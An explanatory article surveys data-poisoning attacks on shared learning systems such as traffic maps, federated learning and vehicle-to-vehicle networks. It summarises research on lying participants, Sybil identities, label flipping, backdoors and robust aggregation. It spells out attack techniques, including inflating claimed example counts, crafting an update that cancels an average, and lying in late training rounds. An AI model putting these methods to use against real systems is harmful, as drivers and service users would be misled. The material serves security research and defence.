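# Data poisoning by lying participants in shared learning systems and vehicular networks

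## Shared models built from participants' reports

Data poisoning corrupts what a system learns by giving it false data. Road traffic offers many opportunities for it. Navigation apps infer congestion from drivers' phones, and researchers are designing prediction models that cars train together on the move. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2024), a survey, describes two kinds of damage: wrong results from models that learn offline, and wrong decisions in real time.

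A participant is a vehicle, phone or organisation that contributes to a shared learning system. A report is anything a participant sends that the system learns from: a speed, a hazard warning, a labelled example (such as a photo of a sign, tagged with the sign's name) or a change to a model. The shared model is built from all the reports and may be a neural network or just a map of current speeds. A liar is a participant who sends false reports, whether for gain or to cause harm. The share of liars, written ε (epsilon), is the fraction of participants who lie. Some studies instead give the fraction of reports that are false, which differs from ε when liars send more reports than other participants.

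### A traffic map and a federated model

The traffic map is the simpler of the two examples used below. Phones using Google Maps send location data, which Google combines to work out how traffic is moving on each road. Lau (2020) explains in *Google Maps 101* that machine learning then combines these live conditions with the road's history to forecast traffic on the next part of the journey. The history might show that traffic on one Californian freeway typically moves at 65 mph early in the morning but at 15 to 20 mph in the late afternoon. Drivers also report closed lanes and broken-down vehicles. If the forecast for one route is bad, the app offers another.

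According to Google's *Roads Management Insights concepts*, a page of its developer documentation, estimates for short routes depend largely on current information, while those for the far end of a long route, or for roads with few live signals, depend more on historical data. A false live speed should therefore mainly affect estimates for drivers who are near that road and will reach it soon.

An aggregation rule is the formula that combines many reports into a single estimate, such as one speed for a road. The mean is the obvious choice, and the median (the middle value when the speeds are sorted) is another. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015) used controlled tests on empty roads to try to work out the rule behind the navigation app Waze. The results matched neither the mean nor the median. Waze appeared to use a weighted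 average that favoured the speed of the larger group of cars, whether slow or fast.

The second example is federated learning, in which participants keep their data and send only model updates, which a server combines. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed it for phones, whose photos and typed messages are useful for training and too private to collect. One round of training goes like this:

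1. The server picks some of the participants at random and sends them the current model.
2. Each of them trains the model on its own data. It measures the model's error on its examples and shifts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions) in the direction that makes the error smaller, usually many times over.
3. Each sends back its new parameters, or the difference from the old ones. The data stay where they are.
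4. The server averages what it receives, with more weight for participants that trained on more examples.
5. The average becomes the new shared model, and the next round starts from it.

In symbols, the fourth step is

wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) wₖ

where wₖ stands for the parameters that participant k returns, nₖ for the number of examples it trained on, and n for the total over everyone in the round. Take a model with a single parameter, the usual speed on one road, which currently stands at 50 km/h. Three cars train on 100, 300 and 600 observations and return 48, 52 and 51. Their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the new value is 51. The server has received three speeds and three counts, and none of the thousand observations behind them. It has no means of checking either the speeds or the counts against the road.

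This kind of averaging is still the most common aggregation rule in federated learning, according to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers. McMahan and colleagues, who invented it, did not design it to handle lying participants. They mentioned participants that send corrupted updates only in a list of practical problems they left aside. They also noted, as a privacy advantage, that the averaging works without knowing who sent which update, so updates could be sent anonymously. That anonymity would make a bad update harder to trace.

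*Cybersecurity Threats in Connected and Automated Vehicles based Federated Learning Systems* (Al Mallah, Badu-Marfo and Farooq, 2021) combines the two examples in a simulation of vehicles in downtown Toronto training a shared model of road speeds. A roadside unit, a small radio station beside the road, replaces the server. Phones normally train while idle, charging and on wifi, but cars have to train while driving, so the roadside unit sets a time window and abandons the round if too few vehicles respond. The simulation used at most ten vehicles a round, so a single liar makes ε at least 0.1. *FedPGT* (2026), a scheme for coping with radio links that come and go as cars move, describes the same basic cycle.

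Honest participants' reports also differ, because participants see different roads or hold different data. This variation is called heterogeneity. The data on one person's phone does not represent the data on everyone's, and some people use their phones far more than others. In *Argos* (2025), a system in which cars jointly learn to recognise traffic signs, each car encounters only some kinds of sign. Heterogeneity makes false reports harder to distinguish from unusual honest ones, and Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues list it among the conditions that make poisoning worse.

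Robust aggregation combines reports using a rule that limits the effect of false ones without deciding who is lying. The rule's breakdown point is the smallest share of participants who, by lying, can push the result arbitrarily far from the truth. For the mean, this share is practically zero, because a single report can move the result any distance if it is extreme enough. For the median, it is about half. The rule's error floor is the error that remains however long the system trains or however many reports it collects. This error can be too high for the job even when the share of liars is well below the breakdown point.

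### Learning without a server

Some designs have no central server. *Adaptive Graph Pruning with Sudden-Events Evaluation for Traffic Prediction* (Kralj, Giaretta and colleagues, 2025) compares two of them on highway data. In server-free federated learning, each participant trains its own model, exchanges updates with its neighbours and combines theirs with its own. After many rounds, the models roughly agree. In gossip learning, each device averages the last two models it received, trains the result for one step on its own data and sends it to a randomly chosen peer.

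Cars can also exchange plain road data. *On Self-Interested Agents in Vehicular Networks with Car-to-Car Gossiping* (Kraus, Lin and Shavitt) simulates cars with short-range radios that swap what they know about travel times when they pass each other or meet at a junction. Each car stores the latest figure for every road and uses these figures to pick its route. *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (van der Heijden, Dietzel and colleagues, 2016) describes two kinds of message that cars send under the European standards: a regular broadcast of position, speed and heading, and an event warning that other vehicles can forward to the area it concerns.

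Without a server, nobody holds all the reports, so each car can compare only the few that reach it. Honest cars also pass on the reports they receive, so a lie can arrive second-hand from a driver who believes it.

### Who lies, and who is merely faulty

Kraus and colleagues consider two kinds of liar. The first is a driver in a hurry, whose car reports heavy traffic on the roads ahead so that other cars will avoid them. The second is a saboteur, such as a vandal or terrorist, who cares more about causing disorder than about reaching a destination. Unlike the saboteur, the driver has a reason to be truthful most of the time, and in the researchers' model the selfish car lies only about the roads on its own route and passes on correct data about the others.

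One liar can run many fake participants, known as Sybil identities. Wang and colleagues showed that software could pose as a large number of vehicles on Waze and outvote real drivers, because the service could not reliably authenticate the locations that devices reported. Al Mallah and colleagues point out that in federated learning, extra identities also raise the chance that the server picks a liar for the round. Privacy rules can make the problem worse. Designers give vehicles short-lived pseudonyms to make them harder to follow, but a car with several valid pseudonyms at once can look like several cars. A single dishonest driver with enough fake identities can therefore bring ε, the dishonest fraction of participants, to one half.

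A faulty device sends false reports without anyone intending it. van der Heijden and colleagues give the examples of a broken heat sensor that makes a car report −50 °C and a more ordinary GPS error that makes it report the wrong position. A fault can do as much damage as a lie, since both give the aggregation rule a wrong number. But liars can choose plausible values, coordinate with each other and change their behaviour to avoid detection, so a defence that works well against random faults may do badly against them.

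### Why a signature is no guarantee of truth

A digital signature is a code that the sender computes from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the message came from a holder of the secret key and hasn't been changed since it was signed. In vehicular networks, an authority issues a certificate that ties the public key to an approved vehicle, so receivers can reject messages from someone who has a radio but no certified key.

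Signatures and certificates do little about a liar who already belongs to the system. They "do not provide any guarantees on message correctness", as van der Heijden and colleagues write. A car's owner has physical access to it and may be able to extract the key. A tamper-resistant chip makes extraction harder, but it signs whatever the car's software sends it, true or false. Even with untouched software, a manipulated sensor produces a false reading that every later stage handles correctly. The receiver then gets an authentic message about a traffic jam that does not exist. Certificates are still useful, for instance for limiting Sybil identities and excluding known liars, but detecting lies requires other methods.

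### Training, use and the aim of the attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) separates attacks by when they happen. Poisoning happens during training and changes what the model learns. Evasion happens after training, when the attacker alters the model's inputs. An attacker who mislabels photos of stop signs while cars are learning to recognise them is poisoning the model. An attacker who sticks something on a stop sign so that a properly trained car misreads it is using evasion, which leaves the model unchanged.

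In a traffic map, a false speed report can act as both an altered input and poisoned data. It goes straight into the current forecast, and if the service stores it as part of the road's history, it can also distort later forecasts.

NIST distinguishes poisoning that falsifies training data from poisoning that interferes with the model itself. In federated learning, interfering with the model usually means sending a false update, which a liar makes up without computing it from any data. This gives the liar more freedom than poisoning only their own training examples, because they would still run the normal training step on those examples, which limits the updates they can produce.

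Lying participants also differ in their aims. General harm makes the shared model worse for everybody. Targeted harm affects one road, or one class of things the model has to recognise, such as one type of sign, and leaves the rest nearly as good as before. A liar who wants one street to look jammed doesn't want to ruin the whole city map, because drivers would stop using it.

### Three measures of network performance

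Network performance means how well the system serves its users, and its measure depends on the system. For a model, it is prediction error, commonly measured by the mean absolute error (the average size of the mistakes) or the root mean square error (RMSE), which squares the mistakes, averages them and takes the square root, so that large mistakes count for more. Al Mallah and colleagues use RMSE. For roads, the measure is travel time or delay. Kraus and colleagues add up the time a car spends on each road on its route and divide the total by the same car's time in a simulation without liars, so a trip that takes 60 units instead of 50 scores 1.2. For messages, the measure is the share of correct decisions that cars make about whether to brake, change route or carry on after receiving a hazard warning.

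A false report can make a travel-time prediction wrong without slowing anyone down. Suppose the usual route takes 20 minutes and the alternative takes 26. If a false report adds four minutes to the forecast for the usual route, the forecast is wrong by a fifth, but drivers stay on that route because it still looks faster. If the report adds eight minutes, the alternative looks faster, and drivers start switching to it even though it is slower.

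Accurate information can also lengthen journeys. Kraus, Parshani and Shavitt, in *A Study on Gossiping in Transportation Networks*, found that drivers' routing may get worse as more of them learn about road conditions, because too many cars switch to the roads reported as clear and congest them. A study that measures only prediction error therefore doesn't show the effect on traffic.

Average error scores can also hide a large error on a single road. Suppose a map covers 200 roads and every forecast is wrong by 1 km/h, until a liar makes the forecast for one road wrong by 41 km/h. The mean absolute error rises only from 1.0 to 1.2 km/h. The RMSE rises from 1.0 to about 3.1 km/h, which is a clearer signal but still doesn't show which road is affected. Averaging over time hides errors in a similar way, even without liars. Kralj and colleagues found that models with better standard error scores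 could completely miss sudden slowdowns and recoveries, and they devised a separate score for those events.

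## How a false report changes a shared model

### One speed on a map

Suppose a map shows the mean of the speeds that cars report for a road. A share ε of the reports is false. The honest reports average μ and the false ones average L, so the map shows

(1 − ε)μ + εL = μ + ε(L − μ)

If a share ε of participants falsely report L, and the honest reports have mean μ, the false reports shift the result by ε(L − μ).

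If traffic on a road moves at 60 km/h, and eight of ten cars report 60 while two report 10, then ε is 0.2 and L − μ is −50 km/h. The map therefore shows 50 km/h, and the app predicts 6 minutes for a 5 km trip that takes 5 minutes.

The shift is proportional to ε, so even a small share of liars has some effect. The error in travel time grows faster than the error in speed, because travel time is distance divided by speed. With four liars instead of two, the map shows 40 km/h and the predicted trip takes 7.5 minutes, so doubling the number of liars makes the added delay two and a half times as long.

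A liar with few allies can make up for it with a more extreme report, but only to a point. To lower the map's speed to 50 km/h, a single lying car among ten would have to report −40 km/h. If the map rejects negative speeds, the lowest speed that car can report is zero, which lowers the map's speed to 54 km/h.

When the aggregation rule gives reports different weights, ε is the liars' share of the total weight. In the federated round described earlier, the car that reported 48 km/h had a weight of 0.1, and the average was 51 km/h. If that car reports the same speed but claims 9,100 observations instead of 100, its weight rises to 0.91 and the average drops to 48.3 km/h.

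### Models trained on squared error

A model that predicts speed from the road, the hour and the weather has many parameters, but the same law holds if it trains on squared error. Consider a single situation, such as one road at 8 a.m. in the rain. Apart from a term that does not depend on the prediction f, the average squared error is

(1 − ε)(f − μ)² + ε(f − L)²

Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives f = μ + ε(L − μ). The prediction with the smallest squared error is the mean of the reports, so liars can shift it exactly as they shift a plain mean.

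This assumes a model flexible enough to make a separate prediction for every situation. A straight line fitted to speed against the number of cars on the road has one slope for all conditions, so false speeds for heavy traffic also change the predictions for light traffic. If the liars alter only the speeds, those predictions change in proportion to the size of the lie. If they can also falsify the number of cars, a single report far outside the usual range can greatly change the slope.

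### Labels that liars flip

Many reports are answers to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a road is icy. Let p be the probability that an honest report about a certain road says "ice". It might be 0.9, because sensors make mistakes. A share ε of the reports comes from liars, who report the opposite of what they observe. The probability that a report says "ice" is then

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = p + ε(1 − 2p)

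The shift formula also applies here, with μ = p and L = 1 − p. A flexible model with enough data, trained in the usual way to estimate probabilities, learns q instead of p.

The model predicts ice when q is above 1/2. Subtracting 1/2 from both sides of the formula gives

q − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2)

As long as ε is below 1/2, the factor (1 − 2ε) is positive and q stays on the same side of 1/2 as p, so the model still predicts the right class. At ε = 1/2 the reports carry no information about ice, and above 1/2 the model predicts the wrong class.

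The table applies both formulas to the same shares of liars. The true speed is 60 km/h, liars report 10, and p is 0.9.

| Share of liars (ε) | Speed on the map | Predicted time for 5 km | Learned probability of ice | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 km/h | 5.0 min | 0.90 | ice |
| 0.1 | 55 km/h | 5.5 min | 0.82 | ice |
| 0.2 | 50 km/h | 6.0 min | 0.74 | ice |
| 0.3 | 45 km/h | 6.7 min | 0.66 | ice |
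| 0.4 | 40 km/h | 7.5 min | 0.58 | ice |
| 0.5 | 35 km/h | 8.6 min | 0.50 | undecided |
| 0.6 | 30 km/h | 10.0 min | 0.42 | no ice |

The speed error grows with each added liar, while the ice prediction stays right until half the reports are false. This is why damage rises steadily in some cases and in others stays flat and then jumps. In a handwritten-digit experiment in *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (Commey, Sarpong and colleagues, 2025), a model trained with plain averaging was about 95% accurate when 30% of participants flipped labels and 44% accurate when 50% did.

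The model's confidence falls steadily even where such a curve is flat. A car that slows down only when the probability of ice is above 0.7 would no longer do so once ε reached 0.25, well before the predicted class changed. The model also needs more reports to learn the right class, because the margin is narrower.

The threshold of 1/2 depends on how the liars lie. If they report "no ice" whatever they observe, the learned probability of ice is (1 − ε)p. On a road where 90% of honest reports are "ice", the prediction changes once ε passes 0.44, but where only 60% are, it changes at about 0.17. It therefore takes fewer liars to change the prediction when honest reports are more evenly divided.

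With more than two classes, liars need fewer labels to outvote honest participants if they agree on the same wrong answer. Suppose honest participants always label a handwritten digit correctly. Liars who all choose the same wrong digit need more than half of the labels to outvote them. If each liar picks one of the nine wrong digits at random, their votes are split and they need more than 90%.

Liars can also choose which labels to flip. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, studied an attacker who sees the model at every training step and selects new flips each time. Chosen flips did much more damage than the same number of random ones, and they lowered accuracy or made training unstable even when the attacker changed only 5% of the labels. This does not contradict the formula, which assumes that the flips fall evenly on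 similar examples and that the model is flexible enough to learn each situation separately. For the same number of flips, an attacker who flipped a small part of a large set of examples could do more damage than one who flipped most of a smaller set, probably because the larger set offers a better choice of labels to flip.

### The share of the relevant data

In these formulas, ε is the share of false reports among those about the same situation. It can differ greatly from the share of liars among all participants.

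Suppose 100 cars hold 100,000 labelled photos of road surfaces, of which 1,000 show ice. Ten of the cars belong to liars, who drive on mountain roads in winter and hold 600 of the icy photos. They label those 600 as dry and all their other photos correctly. Only 0.6% of all labels are then false, but 60% of the labels on icy photos are. Even if honest drivers label every photo correctly, the model learns to assign an icy road a 0.4 probability of ice and predicts that it is dry.

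The model's overall accuracy barely reflects the problem. If 1% of the test photos show icy roads, a model that gets all of those wrong and everything else right is still 99% accurate.

In federated learning, each car trains on its own photos and shares only its update to the model. If every car takes one training step from the same starting model, the average of their updates, weighted by number of examples, equals the step a single computer would take on all the photos combined. When cars take many steps before reporting, the two are only approximately equal.

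### False updates under plain averaging

The lying participants described so far have supplied false data rather than false updates. Researchers call participants who could send anything "Byzantine", after a 1982 paper about generals who must agree on a plan even though some of them are traitors.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that one lying participant can make the average of all updates come out at any value. Averaging was the standard way to combine updates at the time. The proof is one line of algebra, in which the liar's update cancels everyone else's contribution and adds whatever is needed to reach the chosen result. If nine cars report 60 km/h, the tenth has to report −340 to make the map show 20. The same holds for any weighted sum in which the liar's weight isn't zero.

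A range check would catch a speed of −340. Model parameters have no such obvious limits, although a server can reject unusually large updates. The proof also assumes the liar knows what everyone else is sending. Without that knowledge, a liar can still do a lot of damage but cannot force the result to an exact value of their choosing.

Logistic regression, a simple model for yes-or-no questions, shows how tightly the training step limits a liar who has only false data. One example contributes

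(r − y)x

to the gradient, the direction of steepest increase in error, which the training step then moves against. Here x is the list of numbers that describes the example, y is its label (0 or 1), and r is the probability that the model currently gives to "yes". Flipping the label changes (r − y) by exactly 1, so it changes the contribution by x and no more. If the numbers in x have a limited range, so does the effect of the flip.

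*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that false labels have a limited effect of this kind in softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to several classes, and reports the same pattern in experiments with neural networks. Plain averaging can therefore be the better choice against false labels. When honest participants' data differ enough, its guaranteed error is smaller than that of the leading robust rules, which are designed to withstand much worse updates.

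The possible updates therefore form sets of decreasing size, as El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi describe: any numbers at all, updates that training can produce from invented data, and updates that training can produce from real examples with changed labels. A liar limited to a smaller set can still do just as much harm if that set contains an update that moves the model where the liar wants it.

### When false data do as much harm

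*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) argues that in some systems false data can achieve the same result as false updates. Some researchers at the time considered false updates unrealistic, particularly where trusted organisations own the machines.

In personalised federated learning, each participant has a local model as well as a shared one. Training fits each local model to its owner's data while keeping it close to the shared model. One theorem about this setting concerns a liar who wants to move the shared model to a chosen target. If false updates can move it there, then some false dataset can bring it as close to the target as the liar likes, even if the liar runs the training honestly. The reverse is also true.

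The theorem has four main conditions:

- The loss (the measure of error that training reduces) must be convex, meaning that it has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck.
- A participant who supplies enough data consistent with some model must end up with that model as their local one, whatever the other participants supply.
- The size of the training steps must stay constant.
- The false updates must settle down to a fixed value, so the theorem doesn't cover liars who keep changing them.

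The proof replaces the false updates with false data in two steps. Once the updates have settled, their influence on the shared model is constant, and some fixed false local model would have almost the same influence. The liar can then get honest training to produce that local model by supplying enough examples labelled according to it, which works because of the second condition.

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that linear and logistic regression meet the second condition. Neural networks generally don't, partly because swapping two neurons changes the parameters without changing the predictions, so there is no single correct set of parameters to recover. The theory applies to the last layer of a network if the earlier layers are fixed, but the liar must then produce inputs that those layers turn into the required numbers.

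The theorem also puts no limit on how much false data the liar needs. In linear regression a single example is enough, but its values must grow with the number of participants, so in a large system a basic check for outliers could flag it. The liar can avoid this by using examples of ordinary size, but the number needed then grows with the square of the number of participants.

In an experiment with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, ten honest participants held 60,000 images and one liar added 2,000 false examples. The shared model learned to read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The liar could succeed below the threshold of one half for flipped labels because it also invented the images. Some had pixel values that no real image could have, and a version of the attack limited to valid images needed far more images. The system also helped the liar by penalising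 the squared distance between local and shared models, which makes the shared model the mean of the local ones and lets a liar pull the shared model harder by moving its own further away.

False data have a practical advantage for the liar. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that someone who has poisoned their data can hand over the whole dataset and prove that they did every calculation correctly. On questions without a clear right answer, they can also claim that the data reflect their honest opinion.

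The theorem left open how much harm false data can do to a whole neural network. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) provides experimental evidence, but no proof, that poisoned data can ruin neural networks too.

Even with robust aggregation, false data can do about as much harm as false updates. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) compares the two for a class of losses that includes some non-convex ones. With false data, no training method of the usual kind can guarantee an error floor below a constant times εζ², where ζ² measures heterogeneity. A suitable robust rule keeps the floor to the same order with false updates, provided the share of liars isn't too close to one half.

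The example of the ten cars shows why false data are enough to create this floor. Eight cars report 60 km/h and two report 10, all of which are possible speeds. If the two slow cars are lying, the honest mean is 60. If they are honest and stuck at roadworks, and two of the other eight are lying, the honest mean is 47.5. The server receives the same ten numbers either way, so whatever speed it chooses will be wrong by at least 6.25 km/h in one of the two cases.

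The same 2024 paper compares participants whose data are all false with false data spread evenly over everyone. The error floor depends on how much participants differ from one another in the first case, and on how much the examples held by a single participant vary in the second. So if 10% of the data are false and participants differ a lot, a tenth of the participants lying about everything is worse than a tenth of everyone's data being false.

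### When false data do less harm

The 2024 comparison covers training error, which measures how poorly the model fits the examples that honest participants already hold. Users care more about its error on new data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) showed that false updates can do more harm to accuracy on new data.

They measured how much the trained model can change when a single honest example changes. A model that is very sensitive to individual examples may do much worse on new data than on its training data. Suppose f of n participants are liars, the loss is convex, and the server uses a rule that averages the n − f updates that agree best with one another. With false data, the sensitivity added by the liars grows like

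f/(n − f)

With false updates, when at least a third of participants are liars, it grows at least like

√(f/(n − 2f))

With five liars among 15 participants, the two expressions give 0.5 and 1. With seven liars, they give about 0.9 and 2.6, so the gap widens as the liars approach half of the participants. These are growth rates that leave out constant factors, so they do not predict the size of the error.

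A liar who sends false updates can watch the training and react to it. In the proof, the liars change their updates completely as soon as they notice that one honest example is different, which turns a tiny change in the data into a large change in the model. A liar who poisons data, however, has to choose the dataset before training starts and must still produce updates through the normal training step.

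The worst cases in the proof are artificial, and the theory is incomplete for smaller shares of liars. In a simulation with 15 participants and one to seven liars, Boudou and colleagues found that false updates did more harm than false data at every number of liars. When less than one third of participants lie, nobody has proved whether the difference is more than a constant factor. Boudou and colleagues note that the 2022 equivalence covers only plain averaging, so it doesn't conflict with their result for a robust rule.

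Boudou and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that would let a participant prove, without revealing the data, that an update came from a dataset fixed in advance. This would stop participants from making up updates, but a liar could still choose a false dataset in advance and train on it correctly.

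## How model accuracy falls as the share of liars grows

### Flipped labels, from 2% to 50%

To measure the damage, researchers train the same model several times with a larger share of liars each time. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues did this with 50 participants in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020). In each of 200 rounds, the server picked five participants and took the plain average of their models. Each participant held a random portion of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photos in ten classes. The liars labelled all their dog photos as cats, left their other labels alone and trained normally. The researchers repeated each setting ten times and averaged the results.

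Without liars, the model recognised about 69% of the dogs in the test photos, a measure called recall. Recall fell to 61% with 10% liars and to 20% with 30% liars. With 40% liars, the model recognised no dogs. Overall accuracy fell far less, from 78.3% without liars to 74.4% with 40% liars.

Dogs make up a tenth of the test photos, so missing every dog could lower overall accuracy by at most 6.9 points. It fell by only 3.9 points, presumably because a model that labels more animals as cats also gets more of the real cats right. With 10% liars, recall for cats rose by 3 points, while the changes in the other eight classes added up to less than 0.2 points. In a system with hundreds of classes, such an attack would be even harder to detect from overall accuracy.

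Recall reached zero before half the participants were lying. This is plausible when participants lie in only one direction, because fewer liars are enough to change a prediction that was already uncertain, as with the icy roads earlier.

The same experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, produced a different curve. When liars labelled trousers as dresses, recall for trousers fell by only 2.4 points with 20% liars but by 40 points with 30%. When they labelled shirts as T-shirts, recall for shirts fell more steadily, by 7 points with 10% liars, 20 with 30% and 39 with 40%. This might be because the model trained without liars rarely mistook trousers for dresses but often mistook shirts for T-shirts. But classes that are easy to tell apart aren't always safer. Without liars, the model mistook only 16 aeroplanes for birds, compared with 200 dogs for cats,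 yet with 30% liars recall for aeroplanes fell by 48 points, almost the same as for dogs.

### Lying early or late in training

Tolpegin and colleagues also limited when the liars could act. When the liars acted only in the first 75 rounds, recall dropped but recovered soon after they stopped. The final model was about as good as one trained without liars, although a few of the photo experiments needed 50 to 100 extra rounds to reach that level. When the liars started after round 75, the final model could be clearly worse. In one photo experiment, recall ended up about 10 points lower.

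Most of the damage to the final model came from the liars who took part in the last few rounds. Recall for the targeted class was on average 12 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST when the last round included at least one liar than when it included none. With five liars among 50 participants and five participants chosen per round, the last round includes a liar about 42% of the time. Two training runs with the same share of liars can therefore produce very different models.

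Liars can take part in more training rounds by being available more often than honest participants. Phones usually train while charging, so a liar who keeps their phones plugged in all day can take part when most others can't. In the late-round experiments, this increased the drop in recall to more than 20 points when at least 10% of participants lied.

If a traffic model keeps learning from new reports, liars can damage it at any time. If they leave, it should recover as honest participants continue to train it.

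### Forecasts of mobile-network traffic

The error of a numerical forecast has no upper limit, whereas accuracy can't fall below zero. In *Poisoning Attacks on Deep Learning based Wireless Traffic Prediction* (2022), Zheng and Li trained models to forecast the texts, calls and internet traffic in 100 areas of a mobile network, using real records from Milan and Trentino. By default, 20 of the 100 participants lied, knowing only their own data and not cooperating.

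In one version, a central server collected everyone's records, and each liar could change its numbers by at most a fifth of their range. For Milan, the mean squared error rose by 83% for texts and more than tripled for internet traffic. The error rose clearly as the number of liars grew.

In the federated version, the server averaged updates from ten participants in each of 100 rounds, and the liars sent false updates. The squared error for texts in Milan rose from 0.37 to 1.6 billion. A single liar could ruin the model. When the server rejected unusually large updates, the error rose by only 32% for texts and 43% for internet traffic, but it more than quadrupled for calls. Even with this check, the error grew with the number of liars.

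Without the size check, the median and two other robust rules also failed, partly because of how the server picked participants. Although only 20% of participants lied, their share of a single round could be much higher. Zheng and Li estimate a more than 90% chance that, over 100 rounds, at least one will have five or more liars among its ten participants. One such round can be enough to make these rules fail if the false updates are very large.

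### Cars that learn from their neighbours

Two studies from 2025 used VeReMi Extension, a public set of simulated messages between vehicles, to test learning without a server. The network has 100 cars, 94 of which hold data. The cars learn to recognise denial-of-service attacks, in which a sender floods other cars with messages. Each car averages its model with those of the cars within radio range.

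Demir, Sagduyu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security*, flipped the labels of 25, 47 or 70 cars, so that harmless messages counted as attacks and attacks as harmless. Average accuracy across the cars was 80.0% without false labels and fell to 73.8% with 25 poisoned cars, 66.2% with 47 and 53.1% with 70. Cars that learned alone from honest labels averaged 68.1%, so with 47 poisoned cars, half the total, an honest car would on average have done slightly better by ignoring its neighbours.

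The researchers also tried flipping only some of each car's labels. Accuracy depended more on the total share of false labels than on how many cars held them. Assuming all cars held equally large datasets, about a quarter of all labels were false both when 25 cars had all their labels flipped and when 47 had half of them flipped. Accuracy was 73.8% in the first case and 73.1% in the second. As the share of false labels grew, accuracy fell slowly at first and then faster. It was still about 72% or 73% when 37% of labels were false, but 66% when half were false and 62% when 56% were.

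Accuracy also depends on which cars lie. In the first test, the researchers poisoned the 25 cars that had been most accurate when learning alone. When they instead poisoned the 25 cars that tended to belong to the largest connected groups, average accuracy fell to 70.1%. The worst car's accuracy fell to 39.0%, compared with 64.8% in the first test. Demir and colleagues always chose cars that an attacker would prefer, so randomly placed liars might do less harm.

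Demir, Erpek and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, used the same network but changed labels only from "malicious" to "harmless", to see how often the cars would then miss real attacks. A car that learned alone from honest labels missed 23%. In the shared system, with liars again in the largest connected groups, the cars missed 56% of attacks with 25 liars, 70% with 47 and 84% with 70. False alarms fell from 24% of harmless messages with 25 liars to 10% with 70. Overall accuracy would therefore understate the danger, because the drop in false alarms partly offsets the rise in missed attacks.

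The same study tested a backdoor, which teaches the model to treat any message containing a chosen position as harmless. When a car learned alone, poisoning a tenth of its training messages made it accept over 90% of malicious messages with that position. In the shared system, the average acceptance rate across the network was just over 20% with ten poisoned cars and reached 90% only with 70. Demir and colleagues conclude that shared learning makes the cars substantially more resilient.

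The comparison makes sharing look better than it is, because the first figure describes one poisoned car and the second is an average over the whole network. If all 94 cars learned alone and ten were poisoned, each responding like the one in the test, the network average would be only about 11%. Sharing probably protected the poisoned cars by mixing in honest models, but it also seems to have spread some of the harm to the other cars.

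### False updates, from 1% to 30%

False updates can do more damage with fewer liars. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) studied liars who have the same aim but never communicate, and measured how much accuracy fell under several aggregation rules as the share of liars rose from 1% to 30%.

One simulation trains a model to sort Purchase, a collection of shopping records, into 100 types. It has 10,000 participants, and the server picks 1% of them at random in each round. The SignGuard rule counts how many of an update's numbers are positive, negative or zero, and keeps the updates whose pattern matches the majority. Under this rule, accuracy was about 75% without liars, 22 points lower with 5% liars, and about 73 points lower with 20% liars, which is barely better than random guessing. With 20% liars, accuracy fell by 71 points under plain averaging and by 45 points under the median.

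The researchers judged that five of the defences failed on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, once 5% of participants were liars. Earlier attacks needed about 20% for the same effect. Only a rule that compared updates with a small set of trusted data remained effective at every share of liars tested.

Accuracy doesn't always fall steadily as the share of liars grows. FoolsGold, a defence that gives less weight to participants whose updates resemble each other, performed badly with few liars, better with more, and badly again at the highest shares. Testing it at only one share could therefore make it look either strong or useless.

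### The dispute over realistic shares

All these experiments assume that between 1% and 75% of participants lie. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* that such shares are far too high for large deployments. They gave the example of Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which uses federated learning and has about a billion installations. An attacker would have to control 250 million phones to make up 25% of its participants.

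The researchers, two of whom worked at Google, put the realistic limits at 0.1% of participants for false data and 0.01% for false updates. The second limit is lower because a liar has to break into the device to replace its updates. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and modify them, but would also have to avoid malware detection and keep up with changes to the app. For an app with a billion users, 0.01% means 100,000 phones, at a cost of $2.5 million. Someone with that much access might find it more profitable to steal passwords or commit bank fraud. The limits seem reasonable for a keyboard app, but they come from earlier surveys and discussions with experts rather than from a count of compromised phones.

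False data from 0.1% of participants did little harm even with plain averaging, lowering accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 85.3% on Purchase. False updates from 0.01% of participants did more damage, lowering accuracy to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and 76.4% on Purchase. The 9-point loss on Purchase is hard to reconcile with the claim that plain averaging is "highly robust". For a third dataset, of handwritten characters, the paper's introduction gives a 10-point loss from false updates, but its results section gives a loss of about 2 points.

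Accuracy falls only slightly when very few participants lie, mainly because most rounds contain no liars. If 0.01% of a large population lies and the server picks 50 participants per round, only about one round in 200 includes a liar. With 20% liars, practically every round does.

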